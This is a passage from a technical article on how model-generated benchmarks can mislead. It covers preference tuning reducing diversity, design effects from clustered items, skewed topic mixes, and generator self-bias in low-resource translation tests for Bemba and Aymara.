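tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose the base model opens a story in one of two equally good ways, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. If γ is 5, the tuned model chooses the more common opening 88 percent of the time.

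The evidence for α is weaker than the algebra, because raters may be rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

Even without a bias towards familiar text, preference training can suppress answers that only a minority prefers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, with two possible answers, the best policy takes the share of people who prefer each answer, raises it to the power 1/β, and multiplies the answer's base probability by the result. If the base model gives the answers equal probability, 60 percent of people prefer the first, and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives the first answer about 98 percent of the time.

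Researchers disagree about how repetitive generated texts are in practice. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times to each of 25 models. They compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

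Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that responses to one prompt share a subject and a format, so they get high similarity scores even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so a real but smaller effect remains. Neither study compared the models with people. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 604 of the 750 responses compared it to a river.

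A habit that all models share would make a test narrower without obviously helping the model that wrote it. Other habits are specific to certain models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes recurring names as one such fingerprint, with Google's Gemma models favouring "Elara" and some other models favouring "Elias".

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that diversity under ordinary sampling stagnates or declines as models become more capable. Its tests included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Chen, Waheed and colleagues had earlier found more variety in text from GPT-4o than from GPT-3.5, but their prompts supplied a topic each time, so a model with wider knowledge had more to draw on. The Bemba prompts also supplied topics, so this earlier finding is at least as relevant to them as experiments that repeat a single prompt.

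Tuned models are also poor at producing their own randomness. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reviews experiments in which models settled on one answer when asked for a random draw, even though they could describe the correct distribution.

### Why weak command of a language makes it worse

Tuning can't fully explain the Bemba and Aymara results, because the same tuned models wrote the English texts. In English, Gemini's and Claude's texts were hardly closer to other texts from the same model than to texts from other models. The models' limited proficiency in Bemba and Aymara more likely explains the difference.

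*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) examines what language models do when they run out of knowledge. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Small models tended to repeat earlier answers, while larger models invented new ones. Longer training had a similar effect. A model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself after training on its first 2 to 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and did so less as training continued.

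Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a model that can't produce a plausible continuation falls back on a sequence that already fits the context. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes degeneration as a loop in which repeated text becomes more and more probable, but stresses that it has no single root cause.

A large model trained on very little Aymara may behave much like a small model trained on little text of any kind. This is an extrapolation, since Ivgi and colleagues tested recall of facts rather than writing in low-resource languages. But it fits their finding that tuned models repeated themselves word for word less often than base models did. Tuning appears to narrow the range of ideas in a model's output without causing this verbatim repetition, so Gemini's broken Aymara passages probably have more to do with its limited ability in the language than with tuning.

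The temperature of 0, which rules out random choices between words, may also have contributed to Gemini's loops. Ivgi and colleagues found that random sampling reduced repetition but produced more invented facts. Some of the loops might therefore have disappeared at a higher temperature, though the Aymara might have been less accurate.

Claude wrote in the same two languages at the same temperature without any loops, so looping also depends on the individual model. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes repetition in the training text and copying mechanisms in the trained network as rival explanations for loops. The strongest experiments on training data involve only a few models built with one recipe, so it is hard to say why Gemini and Claude differ.

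## How a narrow set of inputs makes results unrepresentative

Repetition like that in the Bemba and Aymara passages can damage a test's results in two ways. Similar passages partly repeat each other's information, so the average score is less certain than you would expect from the number of passages. The passages may also include, for example, too much news and too little conversation, which shifts the average itself.

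### Overlapping items

Suppose a model doesn't know the Bemba vocabulary for banking. If five of the 200 passages are about opening a bank account, the model will probably do badly on all five, and the fifth result adds little to the first four. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

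effective sample size = number of items ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of items in each cluster, and r is the correlation between the scores of two items in the same cluster. Every item counts in full if r is 0, but each cluster counts as a single item if r is 1.

If 200 texts fall into 40 clusters of five and r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so an average over the 200 texts is only about as precise as one over 67 independent texts. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of texts to another, grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

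Writing more texts on the same 40 subjects barely increases the test's effective size. With ten texts per subject instead of five, the test has 400 texts but an effective size of only 73, and adding more texts per subject can never raise it above 80. Spreading the 400 texts over 80 subjects would raise it to 133. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the general limit for a single group of results with correlation r, which can never be worth more than 1/r independent results.

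Real clusters vary in size, and nobody knows r in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that handles both problems:

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × the sum of (score i − mean) × (score j − mean)

The sum is over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same cluster, and n is the total number of items. When items in a cluster tend to score above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive, so the error grows.

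Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the error ratio gives the effective sample size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
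| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has little more than a third as many questions as DROP, but it is worth nearly three times as many independent ones.

Tests that a program generates from a small stock of material are especially prone to this problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 118 expert-written rules for maintaining industrial equipment into thousands of multiple-choice questions. Of these, 5,180 ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule. The paper reports a correlation of 0.896 within rules, so these 5,180 questions would provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones.

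That figure is probably too pessimistic. Their error bars became 3.2 times as wide when they treated each rule as one observation, which implies a design effect of about 10, a correlation of about 0.2 and roughly 500 independent questions. The correction is still large. For the difference between the top two models, the p-value was 0.15 with all the questions treated as independent and 0.51 with rules as the unit. (Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.)

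Clustered standard errors are less reliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations with 3 to 100 questions and found that clustered intervals still missed the true accuracy too often. They recommend Bayesian intervals that model the clusters directly. *GYROval* (2026) repeats a rule of thumb from econometrics that about 50 clusters are needed, so the 40 in the example above would be slightly too few.

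When researchers compare two models, the overlap matters only if the gap between the models also clusters by subject or phrasing. If the banking passages are equally hard for both models, the difficulty cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other, but it doesn't cancel if the passages are hard for only one. The resampling behind the Bemba rankings draws passages one at a time, which treats them as independent. If the gaps between the models do cluster, the leads that Xu and colleagues found are less certain than the resampling suggests.

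The loss of certainty depends on r, the correlation between results on different prompts, and text similarity is a poor guide to that correlation. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) compared which prompts models got right or wrong in four benchmarks. Results were correlated across prompts in all four, but similarity of meaning between the prompts explained the correlation in only one, a news summarisation test. In ANLI, a test of logical inference, prompts that went wrong together tended to share a reason for failure, such as arithmetic.

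The number of categories in a benchmark can also mislead. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates how many independent signals a benchmark provides. BFCL, which tests how well models call software functions, has 20 categories but provides about 1.5 signals, while BigCodeBench has one category and provides 29. A generated test with 40 topics could therefore have far fewer than 40 useful clusters, or more.

### The wrong mix of inputs

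Now suppose that a company wants a translator for equal amounts of news and conversation. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | News | Conversation | Half of each | 90% news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 78 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 70.5 |

Suppose a model will be used equally for news and conversation, and model A scores 10 points higher than model B on news but 15 points lower on conversation. Model B is then the better choice by 2.5 points on average. If a generator writes nine news items for every conversation, however, A wins the test by 7.5 points. A wins whenever news makes up more than 60 percent of the test, even if every individual score is correct.

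Adding more texts in the same proportions would make the wrong choice look better supported. With 20,000 texts, A would still score about 78 and B about 70.5, but the error bars would be much smaller.

Researchers who know the genre of each text can average news and conversation separately and then weight them equally. But a 200-text test that is 90 percent news contains only 20 conversations. Giving those 20 texts half the total weight reduces the effective sample size to 72, assuming scores vary equally in both genres and the texts are otherwise independent. Reweighting can't help if the generator wrote no conversations.

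Changing the mix of questions reorders real models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, labeled by subject and skill. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5 percent of pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Some of these pairs were probably near-ties, since many models had similar overall scores. The researchers also drew 1,000-question tests in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of existing benchmarks. A model's accuracy varied across the four by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean.

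In a harsher test, Ailem and colleagues randomly reweighted the prompts 100,000 times. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the trials, while almost no pair of models swapped on the summarisation test. Random weights don't correspond to any actual use, so these results are better evidence of which rankings are fragile than of how often rankings are wrong in practice.

### Whether generated tests reproduce human ones

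Both effects should sometimes make a narrow generated test give different results from a good human-written one. Maheshwari and colleagues ran an early comparison of the two kinds of test, using six models from 2024. They tested the models on 200-item tests from six human datasets and on the imitations that each model had written. Two of the datasets involve detecting the intent of a request, such as booking a flight, and the other four involve entity recognition (labelling names in text) and sentence similarity.

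They compared the scores with the mean squared performance difference:

MSPD = the average over all models of (score on real data − score on generated data)²

A value of 0 means identical scores. The square root gives a typical gap on the original scale, where 1 is a perfect score. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the models. The table uses scores averaged over the tests from all six generators.

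| Dataset | Task | MSPD | Typical gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | Intent | 0.00 | under 0.07 | 0.94 |
| ATIS | Intent | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Headlines | Similarity | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Tweet-News | Similarity | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Literature | Entities (partial matches) | 0.00 | under 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Politics | Entities (partial matches) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that generated data works for simple tasks like intent detection and less well for complex ones like entity recognition. This fits the model rankings but not the scores. Scores on the generated ATIS tests differed from the real scores by about 24 points, yet the models were ranked almost perfectly. Scores on the generated Politics tests were closer to the real ones, but the ranking was badly wrong.

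Even within Politics, the correlation depended on the measure. It was 0.20 when partly correct names counted, and 0.94 when models were scored on whether they assigned the right entity type. The generators' prompts included a few real examples, which should have kept their output closer to the real data than a Bemba passage written from a list of topics.

Scores can also be accurate when the ranking of models is wrong. *EvalBuilder* (2026) describes an experiment in which models built cheap substitutes for costly benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the substitute that DeepSeek-V4-Flash built had the lowest average score error but put 43 percent of model pairs in the correct order, which is worse than guessing.

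The choice of generator makes a large difference to the results. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 models write questions about passages from twelve existing question sets. Questions pooled from five of these models had a rank correlation with the human questions of 0.91 for multiple choice and 0.61 for open-ended answers. For single generators, the multiple-choice correlation ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.92 for Llama-4-Maverick. These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because a language model had reworded most of the human questions and added wrong answer options to them.

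Several recent comparisons use retrieval-augmented question answering, in which a system searches a set of documents and a language model answers from what it finds. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) compared 100 questions written by GPT-4o with about 100 human questions for each of four document collections. They first ranked systems that differed only in their search settings. Kendall's rank correlation between the synthetic and human rankings, which runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order, averaged between 0.67 and 0.84 on three measures of answer accuracy. When the systems differed in their language model instead, the correlation was much weaker and sometimes negative.

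Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, and that they may have favoured GPT-4o, which was also one of the tested models. Overlap between questions could also have contributed, since the 100 questions in three of the collections came from 20 documents, with five questions per document. If the correlation between results on questions from the same document were 0.5, the 100 questions would provide only as much information as about 33 independent ones.

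A generated test can also be spread too evenly across topics. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares 1,851 generated questions about a university's information system with 322 that students supplied. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and drew on 53 sources, mostly about a few administrative matters. The generated ones averaged 15.7 words and drew on 165 sources. Part of the difference in sources comes from the larger number of generated questions, but the students also asked about things that the generator never covered. Tuning the system on the generated questions led to a slower search method that helped with long questions but not with the students' short ones. More variety would not have fixed this test, because it already gave rare topics too much weight.

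### Difficulty, labels and length

None of these comparisons isolates diversity, because generated and human tests also differ in difficulty, and either kind can be harder. Van Elburg and colleagues found their generated questions easier than the human ones, but in *CoverSynth* (2026), all 12 retrieval systems could answer 91 percent of the human queries and only 12 percent of the generated ones. A test on which every model scores near the top can't rank them well, however varied it is. Some hard tests have invalid or ambiguous questions, and Zheng and colleagues found that generators that wrote more of these tended to produce tests that separated strong models from weak ones less well.

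In the study by Majurski and Matuszek, the longest generated questions tended to be easier, possibly because the extra detail helped the models find the answer. They also found that GPT-4.1 wrote less varied questions than most other generators, and that GPT-4.1's multiple-choice test matched the human ranking less closely than the pooled test did (0.80 against 0.91). But the two tests differed in much more than variety, so this is weak evidence that the lack of variety was responsible.

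A test's labels may affect its results more than its inputs do. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni et al., 2025) used a search test with 51 human queries and 31 model-written ones. Both people and GPT-4 had judged which documents were relevant, so the researchers could change the labels while keeping the queries fixed. In their regression, GPT-4's labels raised a common search score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.207, and queries written by GPT-4 raised it by 0.059. These figures are not simple average effects, because the regression also allows the effect of the labels to vary with the query's length and difficulty.

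The ranking of the search systems changed less than their scores. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) reports a similar result, but from the same 82 queries, so it adds little independent support.

A direct test of diversity would use one generator and one set of labelling rules, and change only how varied the inputs are. Pombal and colleagues came closer to this by adding attributes to the generation prompt, which improved the ranking. Keeping the difficulty constant would still be hard, because a wider range of topics usually includes some on which the models perform worse.

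## How repetitive texts can favour their author

A narrow test can misrepresent its task whichever model wrote it. The narrowness favours the author only if the repeated content is easier for the author than for rival models. Xu and colleagues argue that it is, because each model has habits of style that persist even when a program varies the topic, and these habits raise the model's own scores.

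A model could benefit from its habits by processing its own phrasing more easily, sticking to subjects and words it knows, avoiding passages it can't translate, or recovering better from its own mistakes.

### Predictable text

Language models learn by predicting text, and they often do better when the text is predictable. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that models would be more accurate when the correct answer was probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same effect in o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, o1 got 92 percent right when the hidden messages were the most probable text, but only 47 percent when they were the least probable.

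The wording of the input matters too. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, estimated how common a sentence is from how often its words appear in public text:

sentence frequency = (frequency of word 1 × frequency of word 2 × … × frequency of word K)^(1/K)

They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school mathematics problems into versions with more common words and versions with rarer words, and kept about 740 problems for which three annotators agreed the meaning was unchanged. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

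| Model | Rarer words | Commoner words | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70 | 68.70 | 8.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55 | 71.54 | 7.99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.49 | 88.75 | 8.26 |

The three gains are almost the same size, so a generator that keeps using common words would make a test like this easier for all three models by about the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

Generated text also tends to be predictable to models that didn't write it, so at least some of its familiarity is shared across models. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three recent models rewrite personal narratives and used GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, to measure the perplexity of the originals and the rewrites. Perplexity is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. GPT-2's perplexity was 22.8 on the human originals, 21.8 on Gemini 3.1 Pro's versions, 20.7 on Claude Sonnet's and 17.7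 on GPT-5.4's.

Predictability doesn't always help. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025), researchers replaced the content words in logic problems with invented ones. Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but perplexity did not reliably predict how well the models performed. But logic problems depend on the form of the argument, while translation depends much more on the words themselves.

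Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, studied a setting closer to the Bemba one. They compared 21 ways of rewriting English sentences before translating them into German, Russian and Chinese. TowerInstruct, a small model trained specially for translation, did all the translating. When three models simplified the sentences, TowerInstruct's own simplifications led to the best translations.

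Ki and Carpuat attribute that result to TowerInstruct's training on translation tasks and its knowledge of similar test data, although it looks like an advantage for familiar phrasing. Llama 3's simplifications were easier for TowerInstruct to translate than its own, though they lost more of the original meaning. TowerInstruct was the only translator tested, so the experiment can't show whether Llama 3 would have done best on its own sentences.

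### Subjects and words the model knows

In the Bemba study, a program chose the topic of each passage, so the models could not skew the test towards the subjects they handled best. The models still generated the content on each topic, and they could only use words they had learned.

This limit could favour the author even if it never repeated itself. Suppose Gemini and Claude each know 8,000 Bemba words and have 6,000 of them in common. Every word in Gemini's passages comes from Gemini's own 8,000, but Claude knows only three quarters of that list. On Claude's passages, the positions are reversed. Each model would have an advantage on its own test although their vocabularies are equally large. (The real effect would be smaller, because most running text consists of common words that both models know.)

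Some experiments do find large differences depending on which model wrote the tests. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), a benchmark of proactive problem-solving by AI agents, GPT-5 took three sets of 53 test cases, one each by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for finding the relevant information was 0.951 on GPT-5-mini's cases, 0.882 on GPT-4.1's and 0.564 on Claude's. But GPT-5 was the only model tested, so Claude's cases may just have been harder. The difference was also less clear for complete solutions. GPT-5 solved 26.4 percent of Claude's cases and 30.2 percent of one of the GPT-written sets, a difference of two cases.

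Comparisons with more models have mostly found little or no advantage:

- *DevBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, compared 684 candidate problems from each of three generators. The analysis adjusted for the tested model, the generator, the type of problem and its length. Belonging to the author's family had a small effect that was not statistically significant.
- *RoleConflictBench* (2025) presents situations in which a person's social roles conflict. GPT-4.1 wrote the original test and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a second version. GPT-4.1 had no advantage over the Gemini models on its own version.
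- *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes a test in which models look for anomalies in a text. Generators from four families each wrote a version, and no family had the top model on its own version. The measure compares the author's family with other models on the same test, so it doesn't adjust for differences in ability.

Benchmark designers still take precautions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions for *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about first-person video, and was also evaluated on it. The designers worried that its phrasing, correct answers and wrong answer options could favour Gemini models. They therefore had the model fill in fixed templates, and took both kinds of answer from existing annotations of the videos.

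Unlike the Bemba test, these tests used languages that their generators handle well, mostly English and code, where rival models are unlikely to have trouble with each other's vocabulary. They are good evidence that writing a test doesn't always give a model an advantage, but weak evidence about languages in which every model performs poorly.

### Passages the author can translate

A model that must supply a reference translation with each passage may write something it can already translate. Gemini's Bemba texts are consistent with this. Gemini's error score was 2.73 when it wrote a passage and a reference together, but 8.49 when it wrote only the passage.

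Loops could explain part of this difference. The vocabulary figures that Xu and colleagues report alongside their loop counts match the source-only texts, so the loops probably come from these texts too. MetricX scores run from 0 (no errors) to 25. If all 37 of Gemini's looping Bemba passages scored 25 and the other 163 scored 2.73, the average would be 6.85. By this rough estimate, loops could account for up to about 70 percent of the increase, and Gemini's caution about what it can translate would have to explain only the rest.

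Easier passages also don't necessarily favour the author, since they may be easier for everyone. If caution about references caused the self-bias, removing the request for references should have reduced it. But in the repeated Bemba and Aymara tests, all six figures stayed negative and four moved further from zero. This doesn't mean that asking for references makes a test fairer, because easier passages produce more ties, which can hide self-bias.

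A model could also drift towards easy passages without having to write a reference. In one condition of their experiment, Ki and Carpuat asked Llama 3 to rewrite English sentences so that they would be easy to translate into Russian, with nothing to keep the meaning fixed. The error score without a reference fell from 2.54 to 0.80, but the error compared with human translations of the original sentences rose from 2.03 to 10.40. The sentences had become easier partly because their meaning had changed. A newly generated passage has no original meaning to preserve, so an evaluator without a reference can't detect this kind of drift.

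### Repairing its own broken text

Xu and colleagues also suggest that a model can recognise and compensate for its own flaws. Their example is a looping Aymara passage about mobile phones that Gemini generated. When Gemini translated the passage, it turned the dozens of repetitions of "lurawinak" into a normal phrase about "various other activities".

They tested this by having all three models translate the looping texts and counting how many translations still contained the fault. They report percentages, but the samples are so small that the counts are easy to reconstruct.

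| Looping texts by | Language | Texts | Fault kept by Gemini | Fault kept by GPT-4.1 | Fault kept by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Aymara | 52 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bemba | 37 | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 | Aymara | 15 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | Bemba | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Gemini repaired 12 of its own 89 looping texts, while GPT-4.1 repaired eight of them and Claude repaired five. Even if Gemini repaired every text that GPT-4.1 did, its four-text advantage would not be statistically significant (p = 0.125). The p-value for the comparison with Claude could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.14, depending on how many texts both models repaired.

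GPT-4.1 had no consistent advantage on its own looping texts. It repaired the most texts in Bemba (three of eight) but the fewest in Aymara (one of 15). Across both languages it repaired four, the same number as Gemini and one fewer than Claude. Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's uneven result to the small sample.

The effect on the rankings would also be small. Gemini repaired seven of its looping Bemba texts. If each repair moved it from third place to first, its average rank over 200 passages would improve by only 0.07, whereas its self-bias in Bemba was −0.591. Claude produced no loops but had the largest average self-bias of the three models.

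Loops are only the most visible fault. Suppose Claude uses a Bemba word in the wrong sense. When it translates the passage, it may give the word the same wrong sense and so recover the intended meaning. A rival that translates the word correctly would produce a passage that makes less sense, and Claude as evaluator would probably mark it down. Such errors could affect many more passages than loops do, but counting repeated words can't detect them. A native speaker could look for them by marking the misused words in each passage and checking which models translated them in the intended sense.

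### How much comes from style and subject

Only Yuan and colleagues directly split the author's advantage into parts, though for mathematics and language understanding rather than translation. They measured each part as a gain in relative performance over the human-written test. For the style part, they had the model reword the human questions, and for the wrong-label part, they had it supply the answer key to those questions. For the subject part, the model wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them in place of human annotators, who would have been too expensive.

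The table shows the averages, with each part's share of the sum in brackets.

| Part | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.0205 (15%) | 0.0061 (9%) |
| Subject | 0.0247 (18%) | 0.0077 (11%) |
| Wrong labels | 0.0921 (67%) | 0.0545 (80%) |
| Sum of the parts | 0.1373 | 0.0683 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

The parts add up to more than the self-bias they are supposed to explain, so they must overlap or partly cancel out when combined. The percentages are shares of that sum, not of the measured self-bias.

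The subject part is also the least certain. o3-mini's own style and mistakes could affect the result. It also comes from the same company as two of the seven generators, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which may be more likely to produce answers that match its own.

Varying the inputs mainly affects style and subject, so it can remove only part of the self-bias in a test with a generated answer key. In mathematics, completely removing the style and subject effects would lower self-bias by 44 percent if the full value of each could be subtracted from the total. But wrong labels alone produce 0.0921 of the total 0.1032, so the reduction might be as small as 11 percent. For language understanding, the corresponding figures are 24 and 5 percent. Real prompts would not remove either effect completely.

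A translation test scored without references has no answer key, so the model that writes it may contribute mostly style and subject. If so, varying the inputs could reduce more of the bias. But in the full-benchmark setting, the evaluator might still repeat its own misreadings even if the style of the passages changed.

### Why the repetition has to be specific to one model

Suppose the model that wrote the test passages tends to repeat a construction that it translates perfectly, while its rivals score 10 points lower on any passage containing it. All the models do equally well on other passages. The author then leads by 2 points on average if the construction appears in 20 percent of the passages, and by 6 points if it appears in 60 percent. Here repetition magnifies an advantage the author already has, and more varied passages would reduce its lead.

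If the rivals find the construction just as easy, the author has no lead, however often it appears. Many habits seem to be of this kind. Jiang and colleagues gave 42 models 30 open-ended requests, each in five wordings. Responses had an average similarity of 0.821 when the wording was the same and 0.781 when it differed. Models again compared time to a river, and many responses to another request used the word "profound" in the opening sentence.

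More variety can increase the author's advantage. In the vocabulary example, passages that repeat everyday words would mostly use the 6,000 words that Gemini and Claude share. Passages on a wider range of subjects would use more of the 2,000 words found only in the author's vocabulary. The effect of variety therefore depends on which words and constructions it adds.

Variety would also make no difference if the author did slightly better on everything it wrote, whatever the subject, because every passage would still give it the same advantage.

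The Bemba and Aymara texts show habits specific to each model, since each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other two models' texts. But a phrase typical of Claude can still be easy for Gemini to translate. Xu and colleagues did not check whether the other models made more mistakes on the passages most typical of a given model. One way to check is to have each model reword the other models' passages without changing the meaning, as Yuan and colleagues did with mathematics questions, and then see whether the ranking shifts towards the model that did the rewording.

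### English and low-resource source texts

Xu and colleagues also compared languages. Models write much better English than Bemba, so if weak and repetitive writing causes self-bias, it should be smaller when the models write the passages in English and translate them into the other language. The table gives the average self-bias of the three models in each direction. The generator-only and evaluator-only figures are averages over several languages. (For Gemini in the generator-only setting, Xu and colleagues give −0.174 in this comparison and −0.124 elsewhere.)

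| Setting | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Full-benchmark, Bemba | −0.470 | 0.032 |
| Full-benchmark, Aymara | −0.363 | −0.002 |
| Generator-only | −0.169 | 0.001 |
| Evaluator-only (human texts) | −0.349 | 0.013 |

Self-bias averages close to zero when the source text is English. Some individual figures are further from zero, such as −0.145 for Gemini and 0.138 for Claude from English to Bemba, but some are positive and others negative.

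Xu and colleagues link this to the vocabulary of the texts. They compared the models' type-token ratios with one another, again using Cohen's d.

| Source texts | Gemini and Claude | Gemini and GPT-4.1 | Claude and GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, written with references | 0.164 | 0.259 | 0.081 |
| Low-resource, written with references | 0.597 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| Low-resource, source only | 1.487 | 0.777 | 0.663 |

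The models generally differ much more in the low-resource languages than in English, which fits the idea that each model has its own way of writing a language it is weak in. In English, the differences are also small for source-only texts, at 0.190 between Gemini and GPT-4.1 and 0.111 between Claude and GPT-4.1.

Gemini and GPT-4.1 don't fit this pattern. When the models also wrote the references, both showed clear self-bias in the low-resource languages, even though the difference between them was smaller there than in English. The type-token ratio is also a poor measure of distinct style. It can be the same for two models that use completely different words, and because it depends on text length, it can differ between models that use the same words.

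More seriously, changing the translation direction changes the evaluator's task as well as the source text. For translations from Bemba to English, the evaluator has to understand a Bemba passage and judge the English. For translations from English to Bemba, it can easily understand the source but has to judge the Bemba.

In the evaluator-only setting, people wrote all the source texts, so the models' writing habits can't have affected them. Self-bias still went from −0.349 to 0.013 when the direction of translation changed. This change was more than twice as large as in the generator-only setting, though the sizes are hard to compare because the two kinds of score tie at different rates. Changing the direction of translation can therefore remove self-bias without changing how repetitive a model's texts are.

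Repeated misreadings offer a simple explanation, since an evaluator is much less likely to misunderstand an English passage than a Bemba one. Another possibility is that the models judge Bemba so poorly that their marks are close to random, which would produce an average self-bias of about zero but make the rankings useless.

The generator-only setting keeps the same metric, MetricX-QE, but also changes what it has to assess, from English to Bemba. Automatic metrics often cover languages like Bemba badly. COMET, a comparable metric, supports only 37 of the 100 target languages in Lu and colleagues' translation tests. If MetricX-QE can't distinguish good Bemba from bad, it can't detect an advantage for the author either.

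A better comparison would be to translate both English and Bemba passages into a third language, such as French, so that the evaluator judges French in both cases. It would still have to read Bemba in one case, so ideally people who know both languages would score the translations.

### Chat questions in four languages

Xu and colleagues also tried a task without translation, in which the models wrote questions in the style of Chatbot Arena in four languages, including English, Korean and Bemba. The models under test answered them, and an evaluator scored the answers from 1 to 6 for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. One English question, written in verse, was about the "unseen current" that shapes the fortunes of the City of London. A Bemba question about the future of fashion in Zambia used the English words "fashion design" and "busy".

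GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba. If poor command of a language were the main cause, the self-bias should have been much larger in Bemba than in English. For GPT-4.1, at least, something other than poor command of the language must be enough to produce self-bias in chat.

Self-preference in chat most likely comes from the evaluator. Open-ended questions have many acceptable answers, and a model may both write long, carefully organised answers and score them higher, in any language. Ansari and colleagues found that models ranked their own answers higher even when doctors had supplied the questions, so self-preference in chat can occur without a model-written test.

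Similar self-bias figures in different languages can have different causes. A self-bias of −0.2 could arise in Bemba because GPT-4.1 misreads an answer, and in English because it favours its own style. Scoring the same answers with a judge unrelated to the three models would show how much of the advantage remains when GPT-4.1 only writes the questions.

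## How seed variables diversify the inputs

Xu and colleagues generated all their passages from prompts with randomly drawn topics and styles. A model at temperature 0 returns practically the same text each time it gets the same prompt, so without these seed variables the Bemba test would have been practically one passage repeated 200 times. Seed variables prevent this repetition, but the variety of the passages also depends on the lists of values and on how closely the model follows the values in each prompt.

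### From a list of values to a passage

A short program does most of the work.

1. Researchers write a list of values for each seed variable. Every topic has its own subtopics, so "Public Health" comes with "Maternal Health" and "Epidemiology", among others.
2. For each passage, the program draws a topic, one of that topic's subtopics, a style and a length.
3. It inserts the four values into the meta-prompt, sends the result to the generator and extracts the passage from the reply.

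One draw for the Bemba test might fill the slots like this:

- Source language: Bemba
- Topic: Public Health
- Subtopic: Maternal Health
- Source length: short
- Style: journalistic

The instructions after this list are the same for every passage. The model has to write an original text that is "coherent, informative, and suitable for translation" and return nothing else. The next draw might produce a humorous passage of medium length about the maritime heritage of Lisbon.

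The published lists contain 81 topics, 18 styles and two lengths, "short" and "medium". Fifty-five of the topics are subject areas such as renewable energy or parenting, 25 are cities and countries, and one is poetry. Xu and colleagues adapted the prompts from Pombal and colleagues, who used the same topics and styles with four lengths. For chat questions, Pombal and colleagues also varied the difficulty, the kind of person asking and how well that person writes.

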